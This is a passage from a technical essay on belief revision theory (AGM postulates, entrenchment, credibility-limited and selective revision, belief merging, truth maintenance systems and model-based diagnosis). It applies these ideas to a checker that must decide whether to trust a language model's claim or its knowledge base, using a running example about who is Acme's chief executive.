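Each remainder of K corresponds to one of these scenarios. If the checker selects only one remainder, it reaches a definite answer on whether Dana may sign, even with no evidence. Delgrande and Schaub show that, after a conflict, selecting any single remainder settles every question the language can express. This happens because K contains ¬q and therefore also contains "¬q or β" for any statement β. If the checker keeps that disjunction and adds q, β follows. If the checker instead selects all the remainders, it keeps only q and its consequences. A useful selection function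 therefore has to select more than one remainder but not all of them.

In 1988 Adam Grove proposed making this choice by ranking scenarios. The scenarios that fit K lie at the center of a set of nested spheres, and less plausible ones lie further out. To revise by q, the checker finds the smallest sphere that contains a scenario where q is true, then selects all the scenarios in that sphere where q is true. Its new beliefs are whatever holds in all the selected scenarios.

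Mukesh Dalal's operator, also from 1988, is a version of this method that ranks scenarios by the number of changes. It satisfies the AGM postulates, and in the Acme case it selects the scenario with one change, so the checker concludes that Dana and Lee are joint chief executives. The operator that Delgrande and Schaub propose gives the same result. Both operators preserve the truth values of basic statements such as p and s where possible, but r is a rule about how basic statements combine, so breaking it doesn't count as a change. A designer who wants to keep r has to protect it separately as an *integrity constraint*, a statement that the result must satisfy. The nearest remaining scenario is then the one in which Lee alone is chief executive and Dana may still sign.

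*Representation theorems* show that an operation satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when it is a partial meet revision, and all eight exactly when some system of spheres produces it. The postulates therefore require a checker to act as if it had one fixed ranking of scenarios, but they allow almost any ranking. Any one or more of the four scenarios could come nearest, so there are 15 possible results for the single claim that Lee is chief executive, and all of them satisfy all eight postulates.

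In *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) extend the link between postulates and rankings to every logic with a classical account of truth, but they have to weaken it. In some logics, an operation can satisfy the postulates even though its preferences are circular, with one scenario preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. This can happen in *Horn logic*, which allows facts, rules of the form "if a and b, then c" and prohibitions such as "not both a and b". Acme's knowledge base and many rule-based systems fit this format. An extra postulate excludes circular preferences, and they cannot arise in logics that can express "or" between any two statements.

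### Entrenchment

Peter Gärdenfors proposed ranking statements instead of scenarios. One statement is more *entrenched* than another if the agent would be more reluctant to give it up. If α entails β, then β must be at least as entrenched as α, and a conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part. When the checker contracts by α, it keeps a belief β only if "α or β" is more entrenched than α. If α is a logical truth, no contraction can remove it, so the checker keeps all its beliefs. Entrenchment orderings produce the same revisions as systems of spheres.

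Ranking p below r does not ensure that the checker drops the register entry. By the rule just given, p survives contraction by ¬q only if "if Lee is chief executive, so is Dana" (q → p) is more entrenched than ¬q, and r survives only if r itself is more entrenched than ¬q. Since ¬q is equivalent to the conjunction of r and q → p, it is exactly as entrenched as the weaker of the two. The checker therefore gives up r if r is weaker and p if q → p is weaker.

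Suppose the designer doubts the register entry more than the rule, because Dana may have left without a successor. The designer also thinks that if Lee has the job, Lee probably shares it with Dana. Then p is less entrenched than r, but q → p is more entrenched than r. The checker keeps the doubtful entry and gives up the rule, which is sensible given those beliefs. A ranking of the entries alone would not capture this.

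Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by their explanatory power and informational value, so laws of nature would usually be kept over single facts. In the Acme case, this favors r over p, which may be right. But usefulness is a poor guide to which statement is false. In the airline's refund policy, for example, the faulty entries were general rules.

### Can Dana still sign?

Dalal's operator, with r protected, leaves the checker believing that Lee alone is chief executive and that Dana may sign contracts. The checker's only reason to believe s was that Dana was chief executive, which it no longer believes. This can happen because a belief set contains s and p without recording that one came from the other, so an operator that minimizes change keeps both if it can.

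A belief base does not list s, so the checker drops s as soon as the remaining entries no longer entail it. This is a strong argument for using a base when a company relies on the checker to determine who may sign its contracts. A base is also more practical, because no program can store an infinite belief set in full.

The drawback is that the result depends on how someone wrote the list. Suppose an employee has also entered s separately, perhaps from a list of authorized signatories. The base {p, r, p → s, s} entails the same statements as {p, r, p → s}, so both correspond to the same belief set. But if the checker drops p, the longer base still entails s, while the shorter one does not. Here the difference is welcome, because the list of signatories is a second reason to believe s.

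Other differences are accidental. Suppose a program has merged the register entry and the rule into one formula, p ∧ r. The base is now {p ∧ r, p → s}, and its only remainder is {p → s}, so the checker has to drop both the entry and the rule, although dropping either would have been enough. Delgrande and Schaub object that base revision often depends on "arbitrary syntactic distinctions" of this kind. A designer can reduce the problem by storing each statement that could be wrong on its own as a separate entry.

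Bases also let the checker revise in a different order. The Levi identity puts contraction first, which is called internal revision. In external revision, the checker adds q first and then removes enough to restore consistency. This is impossible with belief sets, because the only inconsistent belief set contains every statement, so adding a q that contradicts the set would erase all distinctions between beliefs. An inconsistent base still contains only the entries that were put in it. External revision also fits how checkers work, since they already give the solver the knowledge base together with the claim.

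### The dispute over recovery

AGM theory has postulates for contraction as well as revision. The most disputed is *Recovery*, which requires that if the checker removes a statement and then puts it back, all its original beliefs return:

K ⊆ (K ÷ α) + α

Recovery is supposed to prevent the unnecessary loss of beliefs, and it often seems right. For example, someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, returns to her earlier beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives counterexamples, including one about a reader who learns that a book on Cleopatra's children is a novel.

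The same problem can arise at Acme. Suppose an operator discovers that the register entry belongs to a different company with the same name. The checker should no longer believe that either Dana or Lee runs Acme, so it contracts by "p or q" and loses p. A reliable source then reports that one of the two runs Acme, without specifying which. The checker adds "p or q" again, and Recovery requires it to believe once more that Dana is chief executive, although its only evidence for that was about another company.

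This happens because K contains p and therefore also contains another unwanted consequence, "if Dana or Lee runs Acme, Dana does". Recovery requires this conditional to survive the contraction, and adding "p or q" back then implies p. The belief base contains no such conditional. After the contraction, it is {r, p → s}, and adding "p or q" does not restore p. Partial meet contraction on belief bases therefore does not satisfy Recovery in general, and Relevance replaces it as the postulate that rules out needless losses.

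Researchers have found no good way to drop Recovery while keeping belief sets, and Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement has gained wide acceptance. One candidate, *severe withdrawal*, has the odd property that, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, withdrawing at least one of them also removes the other. Withdrawing the register entry would also remove the refund policy, or withdrawing the refund policy would also remove the register entry, even though the two are unrelated.

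The dispute over Recovery does not affect revision. When the checker contracts by ¬q before adding q, Recovery requires it to keep every statement of the form "if not q, then β", where β is one of its old beliefs. These statements all follow from q, so adding q restores any that the contraction removed. Recovery matters only when a checker withdraws an entry without accepting a contrary claim, for example while an operator investigates a suspicious source.

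### Was the register wrong, or did Acme change?

If a claim that Lee is chief executive conflicts with the register, the register may have been wrong all along, or Acme may have replaced Dana since the entry was made. Belief revision in the strict sense deals with new information about an unchanged situation. Learning that the situation has changed calls for *update*, an operation that Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished from revision in 1991.

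The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone who knows this learns that the object is a book, she can conclude that there is no magazine. If she instead learns that somebody has just put a book on the table, she can't conclude this, because the magazine may have been there already.

*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes how Katsuno and Mendelzon's method produces the second result. It updates each scenario separately. If the table held the book, nothing changes. If it held the magazine, the nearest scenario with a book on the table has both the book and the magazine there. The updated beliefs allow for either outcome. Revision instead compares all the scenarios and keeps only the best, so it discards the scenario with the magazine.

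For Acme, the difference affects past contracts. Suppose the register entry dates from March, Dana signed a contract in April, and the generator reports in June that Lee is chief executive. If the register was wrong in March, the checker has no grounds to believe that Dana had authority to sign in April. If Acme appointed Lee in June, Dana's April contract is unaffected, and only Dana's authority from June onward is in doubt.

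The formula q has no date, so a checker can't tell from it which case applies. One solution is to attach a time to every statement. "Dana is chief executive in March" and "Lee is chief executive in June" do not contradict each other, even with a rule that Acme has only one chief executive at any time. By Vacuity, the checker adds the claim about Lee and gives up nothing. The ordinary theory of revision then works even in a changing world, because a statement about March keeps its truth value in June. *Reasoning About Action and Change* cites a result by Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern that revision requires only the propositions describing the world to stay the same, not the world itself.

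Besides dates, the checker needs an assumption that people stay in their posts unless something indicates otherwise. Without it, an entry from March does not entail who runs the company in June, so the checker would return Satisfiable for almost any claim about the present. With it, the claim about Lee contradicts the knowledge base again, but the checker can now resolve the conflict by giving up the assumption that Dana was still in office in June, and keep both the register entry and the rule. The translation step has to preserve dates. If it turns "Lee took over in June" into q, the checker can't distinguish a correction from an appointment.

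### What a revision costs

Deciding what follows from a revised knowledge base is harder than ordinary checking. Researchers usually measure this difficulty by how the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. Satisfiability is in the class NP, which means a program can quickly verify a proposed solution, although finding one may take very long. Entailment in propositional logic is in the complementary class, co-NP, because a checker must show that no counterexample exists. One query to a solver answers either question.

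Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that the same question about a revised knowledge base is complete for a higher class, Π₂ᵖ (recounted in *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming*, 2009). Π₂ᵖ is co-NP with access, at any step, to an oracle that instantly solves NP problems. The question is harder after revision because the checker has to rule out counterexamples in all the best outcomes, and recognizing a best outcome is itself a hard search. As far as anyone knows, no reasonable number of solver queries is enough in the worst case.

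A single conflict between a register entry and a rule gives two remainders. If an answer contains 20 claims, and each conflicts with a different entry and a different rule, there are 2²⁰ remainders, or 1,048,576. A cautious checker that treats them all as equally good must keep only what they have in common.

The problem becomes much easier if the designer puts the entries in a strict order of priority. The checker starts with the new claim and goes down the list, keeping each entry that is consistent with what it has kept so far. For Acme, with the order r, p → s, p, it keeps the first two and drops the register entry. This takes one query per entry, so a knowledge base the size of ARc's 1,467-rule policy model would need at most 1,467 queries. *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* similarly reports that, for Delgrande and Schaub's operator, working out what follows from all the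 best outcomes is Π₂ᵖ-complete, but checking that a proposed outcome is one of the best takes only a polynomial number of calls to an NP oracle. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) shows that a polynomial number of such calls is also enough to find out what the agent believes under several operators that handle repeated revisions.

Simpler rules also reduce the difficulty. *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013) reports that, for one standard update operator, the difficulty drops by a level when all the formulas are Horn formulas, as Acme's are. The checker also may not have to consider the whole knowledge base, since Delgrande and Schaub show that their operator can restrict a change to the basic statements that the knowledge base and the new claim share.

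A large knowledge base therefore doesn't rule out belief revision, but revision takes a lot of computation if the designer leaves preferences between entries undecided. A strict order takes little computation to apply, but it forces the designer to rank one entry above another even without a good reason to prefer it.

### The generator's word against the knowledge base

All the revisions of Acme's beliefs described so far accept that Lee is chief executive. Of the four suspects, revision treats only the register entry (P) and the rule (R) as possible sources of error, not the generator (G) or the translation (T). This is because the Levi identity removes beliefs that conflict with q, but never q itself.

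The success postulate requires a checker to accept any new information it is given. Falakh and colleagues describe belief revision as dealing with new information that is "considered correct beyond any doubt", while the earlier beliefs may be wrong or out of date. They rank success above both consistency and minimal change. Assuming that new information is correct is reasonable when an operator enters a correction that the company has confirmed, but not when the information is a generator's output, because a checker exists to find out whether that output is correct.

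If a checker applied the Success postulate to every claim, it would approve every answer that did not contradict itself. In Hall and colleagues' test with Llama-3.1-8B, their checker rejected 460 wrong answers. A checker that followed AGM literally would have accepted them and removed the company filings that contradicted them. If a claim contradicted itself, perhaps because it was garbled in translation, Success would require the checker to believe it, and by Closure the checker would then believe every statement in the language.

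The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the basic postulates, and researchers have developed operators that do without it. Under Success, an agent gives up even its most entrenched belief if a new claim contradicts it, but Almeida and Casals point out that the new claim loses this priority as soon as the agent has accepted it. If the generator said in one answer that Lee runs Acme and in the next that Dana does, the checker would accept each claim in turn and end up believing the latest one.

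## When may a checker refuse to believe the generator?

Researchers call a revision operator *non-prioritized* if it may refuse new information. With most of these operators, the checker first tests whether a claim deserves belief and performs an ordinary AGM revision only if it does. The operators differ in what they test for, and some can accept part of a claim.

### Protecting a core of beliefs

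David Makinson's *screened revision* (1997) exempts some beliefs from revision. The designer chooses a set A of statements that no claim may overturn. Those that the checker actually believes, K ∩ A, form its core. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, defines the operation in two cases:

- K ∘ α = K ∗ α if α is consistent with the core.
- K ∘ α = K otherwise.

The operation ∗ is essentially AGM revision with the extra condition that it never removes anything from the core. Instead of Success, it satisfies a weaker postulate, *relative success*, under which the checker either accepts the claim or changes nothing.

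The verdict on q, the claim that Lee is Acme's chief executive, depends on the core.

| Core | Verdict on q | Who is chief executive afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| r (one chief executive at a time) | Accept | Lee alone |
| p (the register entry) | Accept | Dana and Lee |
| p and r | Refuse | Dana alone |
| p → s (the signing rule) | Accept | Depends on whether the checker drops p or r |

The claim contradicts neither p nor r alone, so protecting one of them only determines which other entry the checker removes. If the designer protects both, the checker rejects the claim. A designer who adds trusted entries to the core one at a time could easily miss this joint effect.

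The core can differ from claim to claim. Makinson also suggested ranking statements and testing each claim only against those ranked above it. If q ranks above the register entry but below the rule, the checker accepts q and drops the entry.

### A set of credible claims

*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) generalizes this idea. The designer specifies a set C of credible statements. If α is in C, the checker revises K by α as usual; otherwise it leaves K unchanged. If C contains no contradictions, the result is always consistent, even when α contradicts itself.

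The definition allows almost any set C, so Hansson and colleagues add conditions. One is that if a claim is credible, so is everything that follows from it. Another is that if "α or β" is credible, at least one of α and β is too. Credible claims need not be credible together. For example, C may contain "Dana is chief executive" and "Lee is chief executive" but not their conjunction.

Hansson and colleagues prove that if an operator's C meets these conditions, contains no contradictions and treats equivalent statements alike, the operator corresponds to some protected core, and that every protected core corresponds to such an operator. But their core only determines which claims the checker accepts. If the core is r, the checker accepts q because q is consistent with r, and may then give up r when it revises its beliefs. Makinson's version rules this out. Hansson and colleagues can also rule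 it out by adding a postulate called *strong regularity*, which requires the checker to believe every statement whose negation is not credible.

The conditions also exclude some sensible policies. Suppose a checker accepts any claim that is at least 90% likely. "Lee or Kim has replaced Dana" may pass this test when neither name passes alone, so no protected core can reproduce the policy. The first condition also prevents an explanation from making a claim more acceptable. If "Dana resigned and the board appointed Lee" is credible, then "the board appointed Lee" must be credible on its own. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes an agent without this restriction. The agent ignores a claim that would destabilize its beliefs, but may accept it later with an explanation.

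*A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* proposes a different test, in which the agent compares its beliefs before and after a possible revision and refuses the claim if they differ too much. Lee's appointment might pass, since it affects one post and one person's authority to sign. But a report that a merger had replaced Acme's whole board would fail, even if it were true, because accepting it would change the agent's beliefs too much.

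Credibility-limited revision either fully accepts the claim that Lee is chief executive or changes nothing. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) describes operators that add an intermediate outcome. At the highest level of credibility, the checker revises as usual. At the second level, it performs only the contraction, so it stops believing the claim's negation but does not accept the claim. This suits a generator that is often right, but it makes the checker give up beliefs because of a claim it doesn't believe. To stop believing that Lee is not chief executive, for example, the checker has to give up p or r. A generator that made enough moderately credible mistakes could leave the checker with no opinion on most questions.

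### Accepting part of a claim

A sentence may contain both a claim that the checker should refuse and one that it could accept. Suppose the generator states that Lee is chief executive and lives in Toronto. If the checker refuses the whole sentence, it gets no information about where Lee lives. If it splits the sentence first, it can refuse the job claim and accept the residence claim. Under the AGM postulates, splitting would make no difference in this case. Hansson and colleagues show why that guarantee must be dropped. Their example is the claim that Australia has both a living dinosaur and a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. Someone who refuses to believe in the dinosaur can refuse the whole claim, though the tree alone would be believable. They therefore keep the Subexpansion postulate only for cases where the agent accepts the first part.

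In *Selective revision* (1999), Fermé and Hansson let the agent accept part of a claim. A function f turns the claim into a statement that the agent is willing to believe, and ordinary revision does the rest:

K ∘ α = K ∗ f(α)

Fermé's example is a child who reports that a dinosaur has broken grandma's vase. A parent will probably believe that the vase is broken, but not that a dinosaur did it.

The usual condition on f is that the claim α entails f(α), so the checker accepts nothing beyond the original claim. If α is consistent with the checker's beliefs K, f normally leaves it unchanged. With some further conditions, the operator satisfies *proxy success*, which means that the checker accepts some consequence of the claim and ends up with the same beliefs as if it had received only that consequence.

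In Lee's case, f might turn "Lee is chief executive" into "Lee holds a senior post at Acme". The checker could accept this weaker claim and keep both the register entry and the rule. The weaker claim would also be correct if the generator had confused two senior posts.

But the postulates do not ensure that f picks a sensible part. "Lee is chief executive" also entails "Lee is chief executive or lives in Toronto". If f selects that statement and the checker still believes that Lee is not chief executive, it concludes that Lee lives in Toronto. This result meets every formal condition, although Toronto never appeared in the generator's output. A designer therefore needs a list of meaningful weaker claims, such as "Lee holds a senior post".

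*Choosing What to Believe* (Resina, Garapa and colleagues, 2020) extends selective revision to belief bases, and to logics that cannot express the negation of every statement. The method can therefore be used with many description logics, which are common languages for formal knowledge bases. One of its postulates, *uniform success*, requires the checker to treat two claims alike if they conflict with exactly the same parts of the base. If the base has no information about criminal records, "Lee is chief executive" and "Lee is chief executive and has a criminal record" both conflict with p and r together, so a checker that accepts the first in full must also accept the second in full. To require more evidence for the accusation, a designer would have to split the second claim in two before revising.

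### When the whole knowledge base is the core

Many checkers reject every claim that contradicts their knowledge base K. This amounts to screened revision with all of K in the core. A claim passes only if it is consistent with K, and by Vacuity the checker then adds it without removing anything. Any other claim leaves K unchanged, so all of K survives every claim.

The generator's output can never correct an error in a checker of this kind. If Lee has replaced Dana but the register still lists Dana, the entry will stay the same however often the generator names Lee. Someone, such as an operator, has to notice the mistake. VeriCoT's published algorithm applies this rule within each chain of reasoning. Because its core grows with each accepted step, an early mistake can block a later correct step.

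A checker can refuse a claim without discarding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *improvement* operators, which make a claim more plausible without yet accepting it, so a later revision can accept it more easily. A checker could use one to record that several generators had named Lee. Repeated answers from the same generator would be much weaker evidence, since one mistake in its training data could produce all of them.

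### Treating the two sides as equals

Hansson's *semi-revision* treats the new claim q like any other belief. The checker adds q to its belief base, {p, r, p → s}, and then restores consistency by removing whatever it ranks lowest, which may be q itself. The expanded base has three largest consistent subsets, each omitting a different one of p, r and q. AGM revision considers only the two that keep q, while a checker that always rejects claims that conflict with its knowledge base considers only the one that omits q. If the checker ranks the three subsets equally and keeps only what they share, it retains the signing rule, p → s, but has no belief about who runs Acme.

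*Belief merging* goes further and treats the knowledge base and the generator as two sources of the same kind. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed the standard theory of merging under integrity constraints, which the result must satisfy even if the sources conflict with them. A common method counts changes, as Dalal's operator does, to measure the distance from each possible scenario to the nearest scenario consistent with each source. It then adds these distances, and the merged beliefs are whatever holds in all the scenarios with the lowest total.

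In the Acme example, the constraint is the rule r, which excludes the scenario in which both people are chief executive. The two sources' reports are the register entry p and the generator's claim q.

| Scenario | Distance from p | Distance from q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana alone is chief executive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lee alone is chief executive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither is chief executive | 1 | 1 | 2 |

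The first two scenarios tie, so the checker can conclude only that either Dana or Lee is chief executive. If a newspaper also names Lee, the totals become 2, 1 and 3, and Lee wins. The result would be the same if the third "source" were the generator answering a second time, so the designer has to make sure the sources are independent.

The result also depends on how much each source reports. Suppose the register lists Dana as chief executive and Lee as not, and the generator outputs the reverse. The distances from the register and the generator are now 0 and 2 for Dana alone, 2 and 0 for Lee alone, and 1 and 1 for neither, so all three totals are 2. Some merging operators instead minimize the largest distance. They select the scenario in which neither Dana nor Lee is chief executive, because it is only one change away from each report. That result contradicts both sources and no evidence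 supports it, although a similar compromise may suit two departments that disagree about a budget.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez showed that merging a single source under a constraint is the same as AGM revision of that source by the constraint. When a checker revises its knowledge base K by the generator's claim, the claim is therefore the constraint. A designer can instead make K the constraint and the claim the source. The checker then keeps all of K but can still use the parts of the claim that are compatible with it. The distance method would keep only the part about Toronto from "Lee is chief executive and lives in Toronto". This is better than refusing the whole sentence, but the checker still can't correct the register.

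### Deciding whom to trust about what

If Acme's board secretary says that Lee is chief executive, that claim deserves more belief than the same claim from a chatbot. The basic versions of screened, credibility-limited and selective revision take only the statement as input, so they treat both claims the same unless the designer sets up a separate core, set C or function f for each source.

In the method of Richard Booth and Aaron Hunter (2018), the agent groups together the scenarios that it does not trust a given source to tell apart. When the source makes a claim, the agent expands the claim to cover every group that contains a scenario in which it is true, then revises by the expanded claim. Suppose the checker trusts the generator on whether Lee holds a senior post, but not on which post. All the scenarios in which Lee holds a senior post then belong to one group. The claim that Lee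 is chief executive expands to "Lee holds a senior post", which the checker accepts without changing the register entry. If the same claim comes from the board secretary, whom the checker trusts on who holds each post, the claim is not expanded and the checker has to revise p or r.

This is selective revision with an f for each source. It gives the designer a principled way to choose the weaker claim, but the designer still has to decide in advance how far to trust each source. Joseph Singleton and Richard Booth (2022) let the agent revise that judgment along with its beliefs about the facts. In their model, a source has expertise on a statement if it can always tell whether the statement is true. The agent assumes that every report is true as far as the source's expertise allows, so a false report shows that the source lacks expertise.

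If the register and the generator both had expertise on who runs Acme, both reports would be true, and Acme would have two chief executives. Given r, the checker can infer that at least one of them lacks expertise. Suppose the board secretary, whom the checker treats as completely reliable, then confirms that Lee has the job. The checker drops the register entry and also concludes that the register lacks expertise on Acme's chief executive. The earlier operators could not produce that second conclusion, because they have no statements about sources.

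In the model, a source has expertise on a question only if it can always tell the answer, and that expertise carries over from one case to another. If each company is a case, one confirmed error about Acme shows that the register lacks expertise on whether other companies' listed executives are still in office. But a register that is wrong about one company in a thousand is still very useful, so a checker also needs some measure of how often each source is right.

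### What deserves protection?

There are good reasons to give a knowledge base more protection than a generator's claim. Someone may have vetted its entries, as experts can do with ARc's policy models. Each entry can have a recorded source and version, so an auditor can find out why the checker refused an answer. A company can also make a particular person responsible for approving changes. A generator's claim that Lee runs Acme has no comparable record, and the generator may answer differently tomorrow.

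These advantages make errors easier to find and assign, but entries can still be false. Vetting shows that an entry was right when somebody checked it, and Acme may have changed its chief executive since. A knowledge base may also lack exceptions that its writers forgot, and a generator drawing on more recent or more detailed sources may account for them. The case for trusting the checker weakens as generators improve. Hall and colleagues' checker was wrong in most of its conflicts with GPT-5.5.

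How much protection an entry deserves depends partly on what makes it true. A ticket is refundable under an airline's policy because the airline has decided that it is. If a generator's output contradicts the policy, that is no evidence against the policy, even if the generator is usually right about airlines. The register entry about Dana, by contrast, describes a fact that the register does not create, so a well-informed source can provide a reason to doubt it.

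According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AGM model of belief revision grew partly out of attempts by Alchourrón and Makinson to formalize changes in norms, such as legal rules. Later researchers had to modify it considerably to use it for this. For example, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo added explicit times to their model of legislation to handle retroactive laws. A similar problem arises for a refund checker if the airline changes its policy in June and a passenger asks about a ticket bought in May.

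A decree is immune to contrary evidence only while it remains in force, and the authority that issued it can change it at will. The law may also override it, as when a regulator requires refunds that an airline's rules exclude.

The stored formula is a claim about what the airline's policy means, and that claim can be false. In An and colleagues' study, for example, the airline allowed refunds to passengers who were denied boarding, but the stored rules did not. A checker that protected the formula as if it were the policy would have kept a rule that the airline never made. The designer should protect the policy document and treat a conflict as a reason to doubt the formula.

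The rule that Acme has one chief executive at a time could be either kind of statement. If somebody inferred it from past appointments, it is a description, and Lee's appointment alongside Dana would refute it. If it comes from Acme's bylaws, it guarantees that there is only one valid chief executive only if the bylaws make any second appointment void. If they merely forbid the board to appoint a second one, the board may still do so. If it does, the checker should keep the prohibition and give up the assumption that Acme has obeyed it.

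## How can a checker trace a contradiction to its possible causes?

To choose what to give up, a checker needs a record of everything the contradiction depends on and of what else would be lost with each item. Truth maintenance systems keep both kinds of record.

A truth maintenance system works alongside a program that draws inferences, which in a checker is the solver. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes how the two divide the work. Whenever the solver derives a statement, it sends the truth maintenance system a *justification*, which lists the statements used to derive it. The truth maintenance system treats each statement as a symbol with no inner structure, so it doesn't connect "Dana is chief executive" with "Dana may sign" until a justification links them.

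### Doyle's system: one state at a time

In Jon Doyle's system, every statement is either *in*, which means that the program believes it, or *out*, which means that the program has no valid reason to believe it. A statement that is out may still be true.

Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified definition of the system. Each justification has a conclusion and two lists of statements. It is valid if everything on the first list is in and everything on the second list is out. The second list lets the program believe something by default until it has a reason not to. For Acme, a designer might enter these justifications:

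| Conclusion | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| p (Dana is chief executive) | Nothing | "The register is wrong" |
| r (one chief executive at a time) | Nothing | "The rule is wrong" |
| q (Lee is chief executive) | Nothing | "The generator is wrong" and "The translation is wrong" |
| s (Dana may sign) | p and p → s | Nothing |
| Contradiction | p, r and q | Nothing |

The signing rule, p → s, has a justification with two empty lists. This makes it a *premise*, which is always in. The assumptions are p, r and q, because each is in only while certain doubts are out. At first all the doubts are out, so p, r, q and s are in, and so is the contradiction.

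The program then starts *dependency-directed backtracking*. It works back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it, picks one to reject, and uses the others to justify rejecting it. If it picks p, it adds a justification that puts "The register is wrong" in whenever r and q are in. p then goes out, and so does s. If an operator later finds that the translation was wrong, q goes out. "The register is wrong" then loses its justification, so p and s come back in.

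Backtracking never withdraws a premise. If the designer enters the register entry and the rule as premises and only the claim as an assumption, the program will always reject the claim, as many existing checkers do. If all three are premises, the contradiction remains. Doyle complains that the system is often wrongly described as keeping beliefs consistent.

The system also requires a non-circular argument for each belief. Suppose the register copied its entry from Acme's website, and the website copied the register. If these are the only justifications, the program keeps both entries out until it has independent evidence for one of them.

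De Kleer's main criticism was that Doyle's system can hold only one set of beliefs at a time. An operator might want to compare what follows if the register is right with what follows if the generator is right. Doyle's system can't show both at once, and de Kleer found no efficient way to switch between them. The only direct way to change an assumption was to introduce a contradiction, which the program could not remove afterwards. De Kleer also objected that the system reacts too strongly to conflicts. The contradiction at Acme is a reason not to combine p, r and q, but the checker can still draw useful conclusions from each separately.

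### De Kleer's system: every state at once

De Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS) records the assumptions under which each statement would hold, without selecting which statements to accept. An *assumption* is a basic statement that may turn out to be false, and an *environment* is any set of assumptions. A statement holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. A statement's *label* lists the smallest consistent environments in which it holds. A *nogood* is an environment that leads to a contradiction.

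The Acme case has the four assumptions from before: the register entry is right (P), the rule is right (R), the generator is right (G) and the translation is faithful (T). It also has a fifth, that the signing rule is right (S).

| Statement | Justified by | Label |
|---|---|---|
| p | P | {P} |
| r | R | {R} |
| q | G and T | {G, T} |
| p → s | S | {S} |
| s | p and p → s | {P, S} |
| ¬q | p and r | {P, R} |
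| Contradiction | q and ¬q | None, but {P, R, G, T} is a nogood |

The ATMS keeps both q and ¬q, each with the assumptions it needs. The program checks whether a statement holds in an environment by testing whether that environment contains one of the environments in the statement's label. For example, "Dana may sign" holds in {P, R, S} but not in {R, G, T, S}. The five assumptions form 32 possible environments, and the nogood rules out only the two that contain P, R, G and T together. It removes nothing from the labels of p, q or s.

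A label must have four properties:

- It is *consistent* if none of its environments contains a nogood.
- It is *sound* if the statement follows from each environment listed.
- It is *complete* if every consistent environment in which the statement holds contains one of those listed.
- It is *minimal* if no listed environment contains another.

A checker could approve an unsupported claim if the claim's label is unsound, or withdraw an approval that still has support if the label is incomplete. A label is complete only relative to the justifications, so it will not include an argument that the solver never finds.

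When the solver sends a new justification, the ATMS updates the labels as follows:

1. For each justification of the statement, it takes one environment from the label of each supporting statement and merges them. It does this in every possible way.
2. It pools the results from all the justifications.
3. It deletes any environment that contains a nogood or another environment in the pool.
4. If the label has not changed, it stops. If it has, it repeats the process for every statement that depends on this one. If the statement is the contradiction, it instead records the environments as nogoods and deletes every environment that contains them from all labels.

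Suppose Dana also chairs Acme's board and chairs may sign contracts. Let B be the assumption that the board's records are right about Dana, and C the assumption that the rule about chairs is right. The solver sends a second justification for s, and the label of s becomes {P, S} and {B, C}. Now suppose a supplier's contract is valid if Dana may sign and the signature is genuine (D). The label for the contract's validity adds D to each set in the label of s, giving {P, S, D} and {B, C, D}.

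If the checker gives up P, s still holds through {B, C}, and the contract remains valid. Doyle's system would also keep s in, because one valid justification is enough. The ATMS can show this before the checker gives up P, by testing the labels against an environment without P.

Removing a justification is much harder. Once a nogood disappears, the program may have to restore environments it had deleted, and every label could change. De Kleer therefore recommends adding an assumption to any justification that might need to be removed, then contradicting that assumption instead of deleting the justification. This forces designers to decide early what could be wrong. If they enter the generator's claim as a single assumption, the nogood will never identify the translation as a possible cause.

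### From contradictions to diagnoses

The nogood {P, R, G, T} shows that at least one of its members is false. Engineers face the same problem when a circuit malfunctions. They assume that every component works, predict what the instruments should read and find that the actual readings differ. De Kleer's earlier troubleshooting program, LOCAL, represented "this component works" as an assumption for each component.

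Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. It starts with a description of a system and an observation that conflicts with it, and looks for the components whose failure would explain the conflict. Reiter's *conflict sets* are sets of components that cannot all be working, so they correspond to nogoods. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict set. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) states the central result, which is that the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of all the minimal conflicts.

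Acme's single nogood gives four diagnoses: {P}, {R}, {G} and {T}. Several assumptions could fail at once, but one failure is enough to explain the contradiction. Kernel contraction, described earlier, involves a similar choice, but only among entries in the knowledge base. Diagnosis can also attribute the contradiction to the generator or the translation.

Suppose the checker finds a second contradiction. A rule requires the chief executive to be on the payroll, but Acme's payroll list does not include Dana. Let E be the assumption that this rule is right and L the assumption that the list is right. The new nogood is {P, E, L}, which shares P with the first nogood.

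| Diagnosis | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| {P} | The register entry |
| {R, E} or {R, L} | The rule about one chief executive, and the payroll rule or list |
| {G, E} or {G, L} | The generator's answer, and the payroll rule or list |
| {T, E} or {T, L} | The translation, and the payroll rule or list |

Each pair is minimal because retracting only one of its members would not remove both contradictions. {P} explains both contradictions with one error, while each of the other six diagnoses needs two. This is some reason to suspect the register, but the checker can't calculate how strong a reason without estimates of how often each source fails.

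The checker may not need to determine which of the seven diagnoses is right. None of them includes B or C, so Dana may sign regardless.

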